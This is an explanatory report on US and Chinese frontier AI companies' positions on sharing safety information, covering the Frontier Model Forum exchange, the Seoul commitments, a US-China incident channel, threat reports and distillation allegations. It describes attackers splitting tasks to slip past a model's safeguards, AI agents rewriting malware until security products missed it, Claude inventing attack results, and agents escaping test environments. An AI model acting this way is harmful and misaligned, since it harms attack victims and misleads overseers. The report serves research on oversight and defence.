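# Frontier AI companies' positions on sharing safety information across borders

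## What safety information is and how it can cross a border

Frontier AI companies develop AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Safety information is what they learn from building and running these models that could help other developers and governments address AI's dangers. It includes flaws that let users bypass a model's safeguards, signs that someone is attacking a model, abilities that could cause large-scale harm, accidents and their causes, and protective methods that work. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and their governments compete over the technology, so the debate about sharing safety information across borders is mostly about those two countries.

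The dispute arises because the same knowledge can protect a rival's users and strengthen the rival. A Chinese developer that learns how someone tricked an American model can repair its own model and also trick the American one. Even discussing safety reveals information. Former officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They meant this as a reason to talk, but an official in Beijing could see it as a reason not to. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has argued for both sides. He proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China in September 2026, and two months later he said that a technological lead for American labs was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers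 were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Sharing, reporting and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) separately defines "information sharing" and "incident reporting", terms that people often use interchangeably. The Forum, founded in 2023, is a non-profit body of American AI companies. Its definitions are useful, but it has an interest in the matter because it runs its own information exchange and its members would have to obey any reporting law.

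Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, usually before anything has gone wrong. Each party both gives and receives information. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred, normally because a law, regulation or agreement requires it. Incident response is containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

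| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all the parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Common learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
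| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Forum's main practical worry is that reporting duties can discourage voluntary sharing. Sharing depends on trust, and participants stop sharing if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. A company will say less in a sharing forum if it knows its remarks could trigger a duty to report. The Forum would therefore leave near misses and other minor events to voluntary sharing, and keep formal reports for events above a defined threshold.

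All of this is harder across a border. Incident reporting requires an authority that can demand reports, and no authority can demand them from both American and Chinese companies. Sharing doesn't require such an authority, but it does require trust, and the two countries' companies and governments have little trust in each other.

### Four routes out of a company

In a closed exchange, companies pass findings to one another under rules about who may see them and for what purpose. The Forum's members have done this under a March 2025 agreement. The attraction is that the sender knows who will receive the findings, but companies outside the group receive none of them.

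Publication makes safety information available to anyone. A research paper or a threat report (a company's public account of people who misused its models and what it did about them) can reach developers in every country on the same day, without anyone negotiating access. It reaches attackers just as quickly, and the company cannot take it back.

A company can also report to its home government, which may pass the information to another government. Officials at home decide whether to send a warning and how much detail to include, and officials in the receiving country decide which of their own companies to tell. Each decision takes time and can stop the warning. But a government can speak with an authority that no company has, and it can ask for something in return.

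The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies first made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are the main example of a public promise to disclose safety information. A company can make such a promise without trusting any particular rival, so companies from competing states can sign the same text. The promise itself shares no safety information, so how much crosses the border depends on what each company then publishes.

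### Four pieces of safety information

A rival could gain commercially from shared safety information, among other ways, and two disputes affect how Americans judge that gain. The first concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is "adversarial" when it breaks the terms of the company that made the original model. A company that explains how it catches adversarial distillation also tells copiers what to avoid. Suspicion of such copying is high. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

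The other quarrel is over export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad. Here they mainly cover sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to AsiaOne, the best chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence in November 2026 was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. The US Commerce Department had just tightened access further, including to chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. Limits on chip sales don't stop anyone from describing a safety flaw, but sharing a finding that helped a Chinese developer do more with fewer chips would undermine the purpose of the controls.

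A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards and gets it to give, for example, instructions it should refuse to give. A rival developer can test the prompt on its own models the same day. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a jailbreak for one model may well work on another after some adjustment, and sharing it can greatly help defenders. It helps attackers just as directly, since anyone who has the text can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. It therefore makes sense to share a jailbreak privately before the fix and publish it afterwards, which is roughly how security researchers already handle flaws in ordinary software. This approach fails for models that anyone can download, including many of the best Chinese models, because the developer cannot fix copies already on other people's machines.

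Technical indicators of an attack include internet addresses, the fingerprints of malicious files, and patterns in how groups of accounts behave. Security staff use them to block the same attackers elsewhere, and must act quickly because attackers change their equipment. A competitor can learn very little from an indicator about how to build a better model. The main risk is warning the attacker, and its seriousness depends on who the attacker is. An American and a Chinese company both want to stop criminals who target both countries. But if the American company suspects people working for the Chinese state, an indicator it sends to a Chinese company could reach those people and show them which of their tools had exposed them. Sending the indicator through governments carries the same risk in that case, and is slower. The remaining option is for the company to share the indicator privately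 with recipients it trusts, then publish it after shutting the attackers out.

A test result showing a dangerous ability is harder to classify, because some parts of it are riskier to share than others. The finding might be that a model can give real help towards a biological weapon, or can break into a network unaided. Other developers who hear of it know to check for the same ability before they release a model, and the test methods let them check properly. But the transcripts may contain the harmful knowledge, and an account of the training that produced the ability could be very useful to a competitor or an army. Even from the finding alone, a rival learns that the ability is possible and gets some idea of how far ahead the company is. The company can therefore share each part differently, by publishing the finding and the safeguards against the ability, sharing the test methods in a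 closed exchange, and giving the harmful detail only to its home government or to no one.

Sharing test methods carries some risk too, because a developer can train a model towards a test of hacking skill. Bessent nonetheless said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange test methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They are a sensible place to begin because a method for finding a danger reveals much less than a list of the dangers already found.

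The last case is an account of agents leaving a test environment. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, and developers test them in computing environments meant to contain them. A useful account would cover the agents' instructions, the gap they went through, what they reached outside and how long it took anyone to notice. Nearly all of this would help rivals secure their own tests, because any developer can make a mistake in setting one up. An attacker would learn of one gap, which the company can close before sharing the account. Sharing it is riskier for the company than for the public, because it could expose the company to legal claims and embarrassment and reveal how capable its agents are.

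This is also the case that best fits incident reporting. A definite event has occurred, and the owners of any system the agents entered need to know at once, as do their governments if the owners are abroad. A public account of the causes can follow. If the agents had tried to get out and failed, the event would be a near miss, which would fall under voluntary sharing in the Forum's scheme.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

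The US and Chinese governments have had a route for sharing safety information, at least on paper, only since 2026. Chow reported that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed the incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and chip export controls were not discussed. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

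President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on an AI dialogue and incident alerts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the Manila Times report *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides would "establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents" and hold a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November. The White House promised the next exchange by November and named the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

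The Trump administration says "Super Intelligence" where most people say AI, so that name can wrongly suggest talks about a future machine far beyond human ability. The White House said that Xi and Trump had agreed on the term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua has not used it when reporting Xi's own words.

The dialogue is what the Forum calls information sharing. The channel is closer to incident reporting, since a specific event would trigger an alert, but either government can send alerts and neither is accountable to the other. A government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel depends on what companies tell their own officials.

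The published wording leaves out nearly everything that would determine whether the channel is useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026), an Associated Press report, described China's one-page statement on the summit as light on details. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

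The fullest list of open questions came from the Chinese side, in a commentary by the account Yuyuan Tantian, which the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) carried as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"). Citing a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, the writer expected the November talks to take up concrete problems, including a common grading of risks, because the two governments cannot coordinate on "major risk" while they mean different things by it. The writer also expected them to discuss which incidents to notify each other about, how soon, what information to include, and what should happen to a side that fails to notify. The writer gave a model slipping out of control or escaping as an example of an event that both governments would need to hear about immediately.

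It is unclear whether those talks took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). Bessent then said that the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The presidents met there on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against its security risks (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and added that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). Bessent returned with an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

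None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or a channel in operation. As of early December 2026, the presidents' conversation is the only confirmed November exchange on AI, and the channel has been agreed but is not known to be operating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The lack of a confirmed dialogue session matters because a hotline is poorly suited to a first conversation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology make this point in the title of their essay on the plan, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

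The governments may also have considered a more ambitious arrangement. According to a second-hand account, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the September agenda included a proposal for American and Chinese labs to share threat information. This would have been a closed exchange between companies across the border, with the difficulties over indicators and suspected state attackers described above. The proposal remains unconfirmed, and neither Xinhua's summary of the September outcome nor the Associated Press report on the two governments' statements mentions it.

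## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and Zhipu AI's Seoul signature

American companies already share findings privately, but only among themselves, in the kind of closed exchange that Nikkei reported the two governments were considering. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, has a looser tie to them because it made the same public promises as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. It promised to tell the public and certain "trusted actors" how it manages severe risks. There is no public evidence that an American and a Chinese company have privately shared a finding under either arrangement.

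### What the Forum's members agreed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At first, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when one published safety information, such as several jailbreaks from Anthropic or a threat report from OpenAI. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what unpublished information the companies could share with each other. All the members signed the resulting voluntary agreement, which the Forum made public on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

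A finding must first fit one of three categories. One is flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks or "data poisoning" (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from). Another is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. For these, members can name suspected attackers and share technical indicators. The third is "capabilities of concern", the Forum's term for dangerous abilities, including a model's ability to act on its own.

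This scheme clearly covers jailbreaks, attack indicators and test results showing a dangerous ability. It has no category for accidents, such as agents leaving a test environment, though a member could probably share an account of one as evidence about what models do on their own.

The recipient may then use the finding for nine safety and security purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum set out in its May 2026 brief: detecting threats, monitoring its systems for misuse, finding and fixing its own vulnerabilities, strengthening safeguards, preparing for incidents, designing safety tests, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, and developing its models more safely. The limit to safety and security matters most for model development, where a finding could most easily help a product. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may generate training data from it to close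 a known safety gap, but not to make the model more capable in general. One round of training can do both, and the Forum has not explained in its public summaries how anyone would check compliance.

Two further protections make the exchange acceptable to the members' lawyers. One covers intellectual property, since a detailed report of a flaw can reveal how a company built its model. The other covers antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may coordinate. Six of the largest AI developers would soon be in legal trouble if their private exchanges turned to prices or release dates. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements deal with both problems, but its list of publications does not include the agreement itself, so outsiders know the terms only from the Forum's summaries.

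### What members have shared, and who has joined

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, is the fullest account of the exchange in use. The Forum said members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about, for instance, a virus or a piece of network software that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

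The update contains no counts, so readers cannot tell how many findings members shared, which companies supplied them or how many flaws anyone repaired as a result. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but again gave no example. Confidentiality explains why the Forum would not describe a particular jailbreak, but a yearly total would reveal very little confidential information. Without one, outsiders cannot know whether all six companies use the exchange every week or one shares findings and the other five only receive them.

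In February, the Forum also planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on this and looking into sharing with governments too. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a statement by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee in June, lists the same six members. As of September, the Forum's *Publications* page had no announcement of a new member or outside participant. No outside company, American or foreign, is publicly known to have joined, though the Forum could be running a pilot privately.

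The published plan is not limited to American companies, but the law may limit it to them in practice. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. If American companies are unsure what they may tell each other, they will be more cautious with a company in France or South Korea, and far more cautious with one in China.

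### Distillation: safety or commercial protection?

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that in April 2026 three of the six members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. This use tests the limits of the exchange. Some later accounts made it sound more official than it was. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described it as a plan the companies had announced and as a defence against industrial espionage.

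The agreement's wording covers this, because someone who breaches a model's terms of use to copy it is arguably gaining unauthorised access, and detecting such access is one of the nine permitted uses. It is harder to establish that the purpose is permitted, because members may use what they learn only for safety and security.

The Frontier Model Forum had made the safety case six weeks earlier in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A model trained on another's answers can pick up its abilities without its safeguards. A copy might write attack software nearly as well as the original but have learned little of its tendency to refuse. Meserole told the subcommittee that this creates two dangers for the United States: foreign rivals can improve their models faster, and state-linked actors can then use those models against American targets. If a developer releases a copy openly, anyone can use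 its abilities without safeguards. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, adds that some copied models could have military applications.

The case for a commercial reading starts with the fact that distillation is usually called "adversarial" because it breaches the developer's terms. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, said that people largely accept the practice as legitimate so long as the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor. That distinction depends on competition and hardly at all on danger. A university group that copied a strong model without its safeguards would create the same hazard as a company that did so, but would attract much less complaint. Some supporters of a crackdown make the economic argument openly. An article in Just Security warns that copying erodes the economic foundation of American leadership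 in AI, although it puts more weight on keeping copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Chinese state media took the commercial reading further and treated the Bloomberg report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026).

Both descriptions can be true, since blocking a copier's accounts protects the public and the company's revenue at once. The safety case is strong when someone is extracting a model's hacking or biological skills, especially for use in a model that anyone will be able to download. It is much weaker when a rival is copying how a chatbot writes or summarises. Limiting how recipients use shared information cannot separate these two situations, because they would use it the same way in both. Knowing which abilities the copiers were after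 in the cases that members shared would help, but the companies have not published that. Meserole said that guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable", which suggests that the legal position is unsettled even for the Forum.

The episode also makes it harder to imagine a Chinese company joining the exchange, because members would be showing it how they catch its competitors and perhaps the company itself.

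The same three companies are planning another body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that they hoped to open it by early 2027 as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. The plans include rules on how developers report safety incidents, which the Forum's agreement lacks. The founders had not settled who could join. Cohere, a Canadian company, signed the Seoul commitments but does not belong to the Forum. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

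### What Zhipu promised in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments. It was then a start-up with the third-largest share of China's market for business language models, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

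Most of the companies' promises concern how each manages its own risks. They also agree "to work toward information sharing", as one item in a list of good practices, in the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) kept by AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. They name no partner, type of information or date, so a company could satisfy this with almost any effort.

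Clause VII is more definite and commits signatories to being publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, which include assessing risks, setting thresholds for risks they would not accept, and deciding what to do as a model approaches one. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they "should still share" these with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

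The trusted actors include each company's home government, which the signatories define as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. That is China for Zhipu and the United States for OpenAI. Each company can therefore keep the promise by publishing a general account and giving the sensitive details only to its home government. The clause does not provide for combining the two sets of details. The word "including" leaves the list of trusted actors open, so Zhipu could also share its sensitive details with a British testing institute or an American competitor, but it is not required to.

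A Chinese signatory that followed the clause would give its most sensitive findings to Beijing, the government that many American officials worry about. But the new incident channel depends on companies sharing sensitive information with their own governments. Because the clause is about how a company manages risk, a signatory could follow it completely and never disclose a particular jailbreak or attack.

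### What Zhipu did next

The signatories' only promise with a deadline was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A framework sets out which risks a company would not accept and what it would do as a model approached them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, includes frameworks from NAVER in South Korea, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Cohere in Canada, as well as from the large American developers. It is unclear whether Zhipu ever published one. If it did, the document is hard to find and so does little for public transparency.

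In December 2024, Zhipu and 16 other companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a second, domestic set of commitments, recorded in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limits, and study frontier risks.

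Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, and some of the wording is identical. The differences affect what a foreign developer could learn. The Seoul signatories promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and to say what they would do if they reached them. The Chinese signatories promised to define "risk baselines" and to take suitable safety measures when they release models openly, which concerns Chinese companies much more. They also agreed to share research findings with the public. No clause commits companies to sharing information about flaws or threats with one another, at home or abroad.

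The Chinese promises, though voluntary, may still carry more weight with the companies that made them, because the alliance behind them works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that its earlier proposals became the basis of regulation. Secrss (2025) reported that in July 2025 Chinese research bodies presented in Shanghai an expanded version that added international cooperation on AI safety and the prevention of frontier risks.

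In January 2025, between Zhipu's signing at home and the Paris deadline, the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List. American companies therefore need a licence to send it controlled technology. Zhipu's engineers can still read published papers, because the export rules generally don't cover published information, but sharing technical details with them in a closed exchange could now require a licence. Later that year, OpenAI, which had signed the same commitments in Seoul, publicly described Zhipu as a rival.

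The best evidence that Zhipu acts on safety concerns came in August 2026, when it delayed the open release of GLM-5.3, citing safety as a reason. The company had compared the model with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The researcher was praising one decision, not auditing the company. Still, Zhipu had told developers everywhere that it took the risks of releasing the model seriously, and roughly how it was addressing them.

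### Other Chinese signatories

Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). The American companies Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time, bringing the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official list, shows no later additions. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed only the domestic commitments.

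DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, but on 3 December 2026 it published a policy on its website that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek will sort its unreleased models into three risk tiers, and the policy sets out how it assesses risks and approves releases. The policy is close to the kind of document that Zhipu promised in Seoul.

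## What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about state-linked misuse

Policies such as DeepSeek's address misuse in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic also describe specific cases in their threat reports, and they believe that many of the people who misused their models work for the Chinese state. The reports therefore contain both safety information that a Chinese developer could use and accusations against its government, and sometimes against the developer itself.

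### From suspicious activity to a public report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows the usual steps most clearly. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its AI model, Claude. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its automated detection, and it published its account about two months after the first signs.

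Publishing last avoids alerting the attackers too early, but developers that Anthropic doesn't contact privately learn of the threat weeks after its partners do. This group probably includes all Chinese developers.

### How the companies decide who was responsible

Investigators attribute misuse using clues in the accounts and in what the users typed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails as staff of a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a case with a firmer link, in which someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. When Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation in February 2026, it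 relied on internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and sightings by other companies, according to TechInformed.

Language and working hours can place a user in China but don't distinguish that user from hundreds of millions of other people there. The choice of targets can suggest whose interests the work serves. Showing that a government ordered the work requires something closer to an admission, which users sometimes provide by pasting their work reports into a chatbot.

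OpenAI usually words its attributions cautiously, writing that accounts "likely originated in China" or that a user was "associated with" a government body. In an October 2025 case, it did not attribute Korean-language accounts that were developing malware to any state. The activity overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had described and was consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution independently.

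Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign more firmly, with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, Fortune (2025) reported. Its 13-page report describes the attackers' methods in detail but gives no evidence that they worked for China. Ten months later, Anthropic called the same campaign "suspected" state-sponsored activity. That may only be loose wording, but it leaves readers unsure how certain the company is.

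### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had reported more than 40 networks by October 2025. In May 2024 it exposed a website that published dissidents' personal details, and linked it to a long-running Chinese influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion). By 2025 it was also reporting users who wanted help with surveillance. One user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to warn police when people they classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk travelled. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had built the system.

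The February 2026 report describes how a user tied to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included spreading negative comments about her, sending politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

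The refusal did not stop the campaign. OpenAI learned more from the user's requests to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. The user described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and thousands of fake accounts. Operators had allegedly posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident and forged US court documents. The user also claimed that the provincial teams had tried models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on their own machines.

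When OpenAI checked the claims, it found the Takaichi campaign's hashtag on several websites from late October, next to memes that matched the plan. Hardly anyone had seen them, and the videos had single-digit view counts. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove many of the other claims. Staff who write status reports have a reason to exaggerate, so their figures for personnel and accounts are weaker evidence than the hashtag.

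In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that two groups of accounts had intervened in American arguments about AI. Members of one group posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other group produced comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy, and asked for pictures of Trump but none of Xi. Its members used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to.

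Neither group attracted much attention. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest of six categories on a scale that rates the impact of influence operations. It also connected the second group to accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, so OpenAI was a target of the activity it was investigating.

In October 2025 OpenAI also described a Russian marketing operation that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised Ukraine. Its February 2026 report covers accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. One of these users asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa.

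### Anthropic's cases

The attackers in the espionage case Anthropic reported in 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful. The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

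Other developers could learn from the method and its flaws. Any developer's safeguards will miss an attack split up this way if they judge each request separately. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers a much wider range of cases, which Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. In the main state espionage case, an operator whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in drone technology. When security products detected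 the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The weapons cases included Chinese military researchers who used Claude for work on suppressing Taiwan's air defences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

### Accusations of distillation

The largest numbers in the September report concern Chinese AI companies. Anthropic named seven companies and said it had "high confidence" in the attributions. In February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude.

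| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | No figure given | – |
| MiniMax | No figure given | – |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by their totals. DeepSeek's figure averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Anthropic's count for Alibaba also grew quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators in June of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The two periods overlap, so either the activity surged over the summer or Anthropic later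 found accounts it had missed.

Most of the companies allegedly wanted the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, while MiniMax ran a service that resold access to American models through a shell company.

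Anthropic's allegation against Zhipu complicates the company's record on safety. Anthropic said that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. It said Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable because of the safeguards and switched to models that its staff thought had weaker ones. Zhipu had delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 in August on safety grounds. Both accounts could be true, because a company can acquire a dangerous ability improperly and still hesitate to give it to everyone.

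The US government supported the accusations on 8 September in an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies and said the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness". Five of the six are also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

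### How China and the companies responded

China's commerce ministry first responded to claims that Chinese companies had distilled American models after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July. The ministry denied the claims but also argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

After the September advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson accused American companies of distilling Chinese models themselves, offered Washington "constructive and professional discussions", and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the foreign ministry told Washington to stop making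 unfounded accusations. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that this reply did not address the allegations against individual companies or the technical account of how they had routed their requests.

The accused Chinese companies have said less. In February, Babu reported for Reuters in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not immediately responded. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state-run Global Times either. They quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. All these replies concern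 distillation, not the espionage or influence cases.

### How one company's report helped another

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes how Anthropic's published findings helped OpenAI link two influence operations. OpenAI had stopped the first, which it called "A2Z", in 2024. Early the next year, Anthropic stopped another that was using Claude and published a description of it. OpenAI compared that description with its own records and concluded that the same actor was behind both. It credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection.

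OpenAI learned that its ban had not stopped the actor, who was also willing to use a competitor's model. Neither company could have seen this from its own accounts alone. OpenAI did not explain which details matched or whether the match led it to any new accounts, so the practical benefit is uncertain. But it needed only a published report and its own records to make the link, and a developer in Beijing with similar records could have done the same.

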